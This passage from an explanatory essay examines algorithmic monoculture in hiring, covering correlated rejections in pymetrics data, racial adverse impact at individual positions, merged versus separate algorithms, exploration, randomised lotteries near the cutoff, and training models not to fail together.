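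No one applies for every kind of job in every place, so Bommasani, Bana and colleagues also tried a narrower search. For each applicant, they drew models at random from a smaller pool, which averaged about 145. The pool contained only models that had judged someone who shared a model with that applicant. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection by every model below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The system therefore made a wide search more necessary, though it did not blacklist anyone completely. A recommendation only put the applicant in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview would take more applications still.

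### Racial disparities that averages hide

Under American hiring guidelines, an employer's selections have adverse impact if it selects one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics passed this test, recommending 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found adverse impact at many individual positions, even after correcting for the number of positions they tested.

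| Group | Recommended, all positions | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

If Black and Asian applicants for these positions had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have succeeded. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that an average can hide such disparities. A model might select too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and the totals would look balanced.

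The applicants gave the models no names, photographs or résumés, so the disparities must come from the way people played the games. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games stands in for race, and that clients' existing employees, whom the models learned to recognise, were not very diverse. She said that the research contains no causal evidence. Only about 40 per cent of applicants stated their race. Adverse impact justifies an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law.

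Someone who faces a biased model at one employer may do well at the next, so these disparities do not measure systemic exclusion. They also do not show that one vendor is worse than many, because 156 employers using their own methods might have treated these groups just as unequally, or more so.

### Weak applicants or shared mistakes?

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues used data from the largest earlier experiment on hiring in the United States to see whether systemic exclusion happens only with algorithms. Between 2019 and 2021, Patrick Kline and two other economists had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies and recorded which ones led to a call. Bommasani's team treated applications with the same name and personal traits as coming from one person, and counted how often no company called that person.

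| Applications sent | No call, if firms decided independently | No call, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Here, the outcomes were close to what independent decisions would produce, and the difference was not statistically significant. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

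The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Kline and his colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, to isolate the effects of traits such as race and age. Real applicants differ much more. The experiment had hardly any weak applicants for every firm to reject, so the firms' decisions would look independent even if the firms agreed closely about who is good. A fair comparison would need real people applying to firms that screen in different ways.

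Differences between applicants can produce a large excess on their own. Suppose one applicant in five has only a 20 per cent chance of passing any screen and the rest have a 68 per cent chance, which gives an average pass rate of 58 per cent, as at pymetrics. Suppose also that once we know which kind of applicant someone is, every decision is independent. The share of people whom everyone rejects is then:

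0.2 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.8 × 0.32ⁿ

where n is the number of applications. This gives 9 per cent for four applications and 2 per cent for ten, and it falls below 0.1 per cent at 24. The corresponding figures at pymetrics were 10 per cent, 4 per cent and 25 applications. So the excess over the independent baseline is roughly what one would see if the models made no shared mistakes at all. Weak applicants here play the same part as hard questions in tests of AI models, where, as Jo and colleagues found, allowing for difficulty can remove most of the apparent excess agreement.

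The same numbers also fit the opposite explanation, in which the one applicant in five is a capable worker who is bad at the games, and all the models are wrong to reject them. The records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because they contain no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success at work.

Some evidence suggests that models share mistakes about good candidates. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied sets of models that predict equally well, from which an organisation could in principle choose one that treats a given person better. They found structural biases that cause all the equally good models to rate some qualified people as risky, so switching between these models would not help those people.

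An employer could find out which explanation is right by letting some applicants through the first stage at random and seeing how they do, as Bana recommends. If applicants the algorithm would have rejected do well, the rejections were mistakes. The test uses up some interviews, and it gives a few of the people whom every algorithm would reject a chance to be interviewed.

### If the number of jobs is fixed

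Hedden and Raghavan think that the objection fails even if everyone uses the same algorithm. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, monoculture changes who is left out but not how many are, as in the example with CVs and cover letters. Someone rejected by one firm can still find a job, because a second firm with the same list can hire the runner-up. Separate algorithms would leave fewer people jobless only if they created more jobs.

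Kim and colleagues' second simulation had 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each, so half of the applicants went without a job whichever models the firms used. When all the firms used the same model, the people who were hired got jobs at firms they liked better, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms ranked people at random. Sharing a model excluded the most people from interviews, but it was the best arrangement for those who were hired and for those who could not send many applications.

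The argument does not apply to screening, because the number of people whom at least one recruiter considers is not fixed. Suppose the same 100 people apply to two firms. At each firm, an algorithm passes 50 of them to a recruiter, who hires ten. If the firms share the algorithm, 50 people reach no recruiter. If their algorithms are independent, on average 25 do. Either way, the recruiters read 100 applications in total, and 80 people end up without a job. The pymetrics figures count people who failed to reach a recruiter, not people who failed to find work.

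Hedden and Raghavan anticipate this reply and doubt that being seen by a human matters much to someone who still doesn't get the job. They accept that an interview can give people practice and confidence. But they argue that people who are screened out did have a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the title when the season began. So they set screening aside and study a market in which algorithms make the whole decision, reasoning that if this extreme form of monoculture is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too.

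That inference is doubtful, because screening can also change who gets the jobs. Recruiters can correct an algorithm's misjudgement of an applicant only if the application reaches them. If a screen wrongly rejects a good applicant 20 per cent of the time, sharing it hides that applicant from both firms 20 per cent of the time, while two independent screens hide the applicant from both only 4 per cent of the time. How much this matters depends on whether recruiters can recognise the good applicants they see, and on how independent separate screens are. In Kim and colleagues' test of résumés, separate screens were far from independent.

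A fixed number of jobs also leaves open whether the same kinds of people would miss out. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can lose out without being at the bottom of any list. If every firm ranks someone second and each has a different favourite, that person gets nothing. So although one algorithm might put a whole racial group at the bottom and 90 are unlikely to all do so, using 90 may not protect the group. They conclude that monoculture is riskier for a group if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group or other, and safer if none is. They add that bias may be easier to detect in a single algorithm. The pymetrics research partly supports this, because one vendor held comparable records for 156 employers, but the disparities didn't show up until someone analysed each position separately.

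Monoculture might also exclude the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can do this too. Suppose two firms have one job each. One ranks Ada first, Bo second and Cy third, and the other ranks them in the opposite order, so Ada and Cy get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Ada and Cy get the jobs again and Bo is still unemployed. With one shared ranking, a change in who is at the bottom always changes who is left out. They are right that this could happen, but nobody has yet followed applicants for long enough to show which system leaves people unemployed for longer.

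The argument from fixed numbers is often weaker still outside hiring. A bank that lends to everyone above a certain score can make more loans if more people qualify, and a speech recogniser can handle one more accent without becoming worse for its other users. If every lender wrongly rejects the same borrower, or every voice assistant misrecognises the same speaker's words, no one else necessarily gains.

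## Is it better to merge the algorithms or keep them separate?

Firms that judge applicants separately together have many estimates of each person, but each firm uses only its own. Hedden and Raghavan argue that one algorithm could average all these estimates into a score that every firm shares. In the earlier example with CVs and cover letters, reading different documents raised the share of hires who were highly productive from 69 to 73 per cent. If both firms hired on the average of the two scores, the share would be 76 per cent.

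A merged algorithm can always do at least as well as the separate ones, since it could simulate them and copy the result. It can often do better because it can combine the scores in different ways, while a market of separate firms can in effect use only each applicant's highest score.

Using an applicant's highest score wastes information when noise is normally distributed. Compared with a single score, the mean of ten independent scores has about 0.32 times the noise, and the highest of the ten has about 0.59 times. The highest score is also too high, but by about the same amount for everyone, so this does not affect the ranking. For normal noise, no other way of combining the scores is more accurate than the mean.

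For other kinds of noise, the mean can be the wrong choice. When the noise in Ada's and Bo's scores was uniform, 25 firms wrongly ranked Bo above Ada 0.2 per cent of the time using the highest score, and would have done so about 0.7 per cent of the time using the mean. When a few scores are wildly wrong, the highest score becomes useless and the median would be safer. Whoever builds a merged algorithm can choose the rule that suits the noise.

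Hedden and Raghavan tested the idea in simulations with 1,000 candidates, whose true values had a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate was a candidate's true value plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. All the firms shared one estimate of each candidate under ordinary monoculture, while each firm had its own under polyculture. The merged algorithm used the mean of those separate estimates. In one version, firms took turns hiring one person each. In the other, each firm had ten jobs, and candidates had random preferences among the firms.

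The merged algorithm made the best hires in both versions, whatever the number of firms, followed closely by polyculture and then the single ordinary algorithm. The differences are modest because even a single estimate is already good at this level of noise. The set-up implies that a single algorithm's hires are worth about 89 per cent as much as the best possible hires, and that a merged algorithm built from ten firms raises this to about 99 per cent.

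Merging may also reduce the incentive to game the system. Under polyculture, an applicant who learns to beat one firm's test can get a job there. If the ten firms average their scores, a trick that adds ten points to one score adds only one point to the average.

### Who would supply the separate estimates?

The merged algorithm beats an ordinary one in these simulations because it has more information, but somebody has to collect that information. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of one algorithm that uses a personality test and another that searches applicants' social media. Each source may add so little to the other that nobody building a central algorithm would pay for both.

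They reply that competition should reward firms that find good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks, and they cite Robert Kleinberg and colleagues' bound on the price of anarchy. But the proof of that bound assumes that rankings cost nothing to use and that the errors in different rankings are independent. It therefore doesn't show that firms would pay for new information, or that the information they bought would be independent.

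A firm that contributes to a merged score has even less reason to pay for its own evaluations. Suppose ten firms pool their estimates, as in the simulations, and one stops evaluating applicants and relies on the other nine. The average value of the people hired falls by only about 0.1 per cent, and the firm saves the cost of its evaluations. If nine firms do this, the merged score is one firm's estimate and the value falls by about 9 per cent.

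Firms may also refuse to share what they know, because that knowledge gives them an advantage over rivals. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026) models competing sellers that can pool private information through a platform. If the pooled information is not precise enough, some sellers stay out. The platform can persuade them all to join by adding random noise to what it passes on, though this presumably makes the pooled estimate less useful.

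A vendor that serves many employers could merge its own models without asking anyone. However, the vendor in the 2026 hiring data scored each applicant on a single set of game results, so averaging its models would not remove errors caused by an applicant's bad session.

Shared errors limit any merged algorithm in the same way. In the simulated market, merging the scores of ten firms with independent errors raises the average value of the people hired by about 10 per cent over a single algorithm. If the errors have a correlation of 0.65, as Kim and colleagues found for typical pairs of models rating résumés, the gain is about 3 per cent. Merging separate human judgements is harder in practice. Hedden and Raghavan concede that it would mean asking every firm's hiring manager about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

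### Exploration

Separate algorithms may also have the advantage of trying different things. A bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, is a repeated choice among options whose average payoffs are unknown. Each choice reveals only the chosen option's payoff that time. Choosing whatever looks best so far is exploitation, and trying a less certain option to learn about it is exploration.

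People who always choose the option that looks best so far can abandon the best one for good. Suppose one plumber, Pat, satisfies 70 per cent of customers and another, Quinn, satisfies 50 per cent. Pat's first customer is unhappy and Quinn's is happy, which happens 15 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.5). Everyone else reads all the reviews and hires the plumber with the higher average. Pat's average is zero, and Quinn's will always be above zero because of that first good review, so nobody hires Pat again. People in an information cascade go wrong because they cannot see one another's evidence. These customers see all of it, but none of them has a reason to hire Pat and add to it.

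Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove in *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) that such failures remain likely even if both options start with many reviews. Pessimistic customers, who mark down options they are unsure about, do not help. A small share of optimists, who judge uncertain options favourably, largely prevents these failures.

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, show that when people each choose several times and explore for their own benefit, the group typically still explores too little. Each person explores only as much as their own few choices justify, so the group can give up on the better option. The researchers conclude that something outside the group has to drive exploration.

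Separate groups make it less likely that everyone gives up on the same option. If each of three towns starts with its own first reviews of Pat and Quinn, all three get stuck in this way only 0.3 per cent of the time. Hedden and Raghavan prove more generally that, over a long enough run, an observer who sees every group's results will identify the better of two options more often if people learned in separate groups than if they all shared their results. When some groups settle on one option and some on the other, the observer has plenty of evidence about both. In simulations with 1,000 choices, more groups meant fewer failures.

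In the theorem, all the groups start with the same initial reviews, so if those are as misleading as Pat's and Quinn's, every group makes the same mistake. Separation also does little for the customers. A separate group is as likely to get stuck in the long run as everyone together would be, so on average the same share of people end up with the worse plumber. Customers benefit only if someone compares the groups and tells them which plumber is better.

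Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, but they give several reasons why it may matter less in practice:

- Google, Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately show some results that they rate lower, to learn about them. A standard method ranks options by the top of the plausible range for each one's payoff, which favours options with little evidence. When Danielle Li and two co-authors tried this on a large company's hiring data, it chose a more diverse set of candidates than methods that ranked people by estimated quality alone.
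- People differ in their tastes, and some ignore recommendations, so a shared algorithm gets some exploration for free.
- In hiring, firms that lose their favourite have to try someone else.

To test the last point, they simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates. Every firm hired one person per round and saw how everyone's hires performed. Polyculture still beat a single ordinary algorithm, both in the total value of the people hired and in how well an observer with all the information could identify the best candidates at the end. But an algorithm that pooled the firms' initial information did much better than either in total value, and matched polyculture on the second measure. Real firms rarely publish how their employees perform, so firms in a real market would probably learn less under any of these systems.

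*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market where language models make the decisions and prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. The models agreed strongly on a favourite on the first day, but whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's rules, not on which models took part.

### Lotteries near the cutoff

Firms can share an algorithm without always rejecting the same people if they make some decisions at random. Suppose Bo scores just below the cutoff at three firms that use the same algorithm. Without a lottery, all three reject him. If each firm gives him a 40 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance that all three reject him falls to 22 per cent. Each firm has to hold its own draw, because if the vendor held a single draw for all of them, every firm would again reject the same people.

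Kathleen Creel defends randomisation because people shut out everywhere could reasonably object to the system if an easy alternative would exclude fewer people. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) adds an argument from the philosopher John Broome. If two patients need the same kidney and their chances of survival with it are 51 and 49 per cent, it seems unfair to give the second patient no chance of getting it. Broome would hold a lottery weighted by the strength of each person's claim.

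A weighted lottery looks much worse if one person has a 99 per cent chance of survival and the other 1 per cent. Jain and colleagues therefore propose giving some places outright to the people with the strongest claims and holding a lottery for the rest among people near the cutoff. In their simulations with more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected by every decision-maker fell by more than 20 per cent under a lottery that lowered the expected value of the selections by 2 per cent.

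They also measured how much accuracy a lottery would lose, using Swiss unemployment records from 2003. The task was to choose the quarter of people most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year without help. Choosing strictly by the models' predictions was right about 63 per cent of the time. Filling half of the places by lottery among people near the cutoff lowered this by only 0.8 per cent.

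Another way to choose who enters the lottery is to use disagreement between versions of the same model. The researchers trained 11 versions of each model on different samples of the data. People whom all 11 chose got a place, and the rest had a chance in proportion to the number of versions that chose them. The table compares this method with a lottery among people near the cutoff for the same number of places.

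| Type of model | Places decided by lottery | Right without a lottery | Right, lottery by disagreement | Right, lottery near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

Lotteries do little harm here because they randomise among people the models can barely distinguish. The decision tree's predictions depended heavily on its training data, so its versions differed most and its lottery covered most of the places.

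Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires randomness. Job candidates are not equally qualified, and perhaps the jobs should simply go to the best. Even if each person's chance should be proportional to merit, adding randomness can make a system less fair. If two candidates' fair chances are 90 and 10 per cent, giving the job to the first is closer to those chances than tossing a coin. This objection is weaker against a lottery confined to people whose scores are nearly equal. Such a lottery also shows how people just below the cutoff perform, a kind of exploration that a group of self-interested users fails to provide.

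Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their case for randomisation, because a court should judge each defendant on the facts and not in comparison with others. They also reject the idea that inconsistent human judges already provide enough randomness, because social biases can concentrate the judges' mistakes on the same groups.

### Limits on one vendor's share

Creel and Hellman propose stopping one company's algorithm from dominating an industry, which would act on the market instead of on individual decisions. Some markets are highly concentrated. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 report that more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used HireVue.

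A cap on market share would help only if the other vendors made different mistakes. Kim and colleagues' test of résumé ratings suggests that they might not, since models' errors were about as correlated between companies as within them. A cap could also keep some firms from using the most accurate algorithm, prevent a merged algorithm from serving the whole market, and spread the records needed for an audit across vendors. A regulator could instead measure how often all the algorithms in a market reject the same qualified people, but it would first have to determine who is qualified.

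### Training models not to fail together

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether one set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all misjudge the same person. Their results are theorems about yes-or-no decisions.

The simplest method is to train each model on its own independent sample, which makes their mistakes about any given person independent. For three models, this takes three times as much data.

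Training several models on the same data helps with only some mistakes. Many training methods make random choices, such as the order of the examples, so repeating the training can give a different answer. Another run may correct a wrong rejection caused by an unlucky random choice, but it will probably repeat one caused by unrepresentative data.

Cohen and colleagues prove that repeated runs work for methods that are "replicable" in a certain sense. If the random choices are fixed, such a method gives the same verdict on a person for most samples of data. Suppose q is the chance that one run misjudges the person, and ρ (here not an error correlation) is the chance that two samples give different verdicts. Then, for all but a small share of samples, the chance that k runs all misjudge the person is at most:

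(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This may fail for at most a fraction √ρ of samples. If q is 0.1 and ρ is 0.0001, then for at least 99 samples in 100, all five runs fail together at most 0.04 per cent of the time. But the data needed to make a method this stable grow roughly with 1/ρ² or faster. Cohen and colleagues recommend splitting the data among the models instead, unless stability is useful for other reasons.

No training method can make up for a group that is missing from the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small group with an unusual career history. A random sample of 1,000 qualified applicants contains nobody from that group 37 per cent of the time, and every model trained on it may then reject everyone in the group. With 5,000 people, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7 per cent. Each further tenfold reduction in that chance takes about 2,300 more people. Cohen and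 colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed grows in this way whatever the training method.

A shared base model creates the same kind of problem. Suppose half of the base models a vendor might build would lead a firm to reject Ada 40 per cent of the time, and the other half never would. Two firms with separate base models would both reject her 4 per cent of the time. Two firms that adapt the same base model would both reject her 8 per cent of the time, even if they do the rest of the training independently.

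If models make independent errors, whether to merge them depends on which kind of error is worse. Suppose three such models each misjudge about 10 per cent of qualified applicants and 10 per cent of unqualified ones. A majority vote misjudges about 2.8 per cent of each group. If three firms each use a different model instead, all three reject a qualified applicant only 0.1 per cent of the time, but at least one accepts an unqualified applicant 27 per cent of the time. Keeping the models separate therefore suits decisions where wrongly shutting someone out is much worse than wrongly letting someone in, such as a first screening that a recruiter will check.
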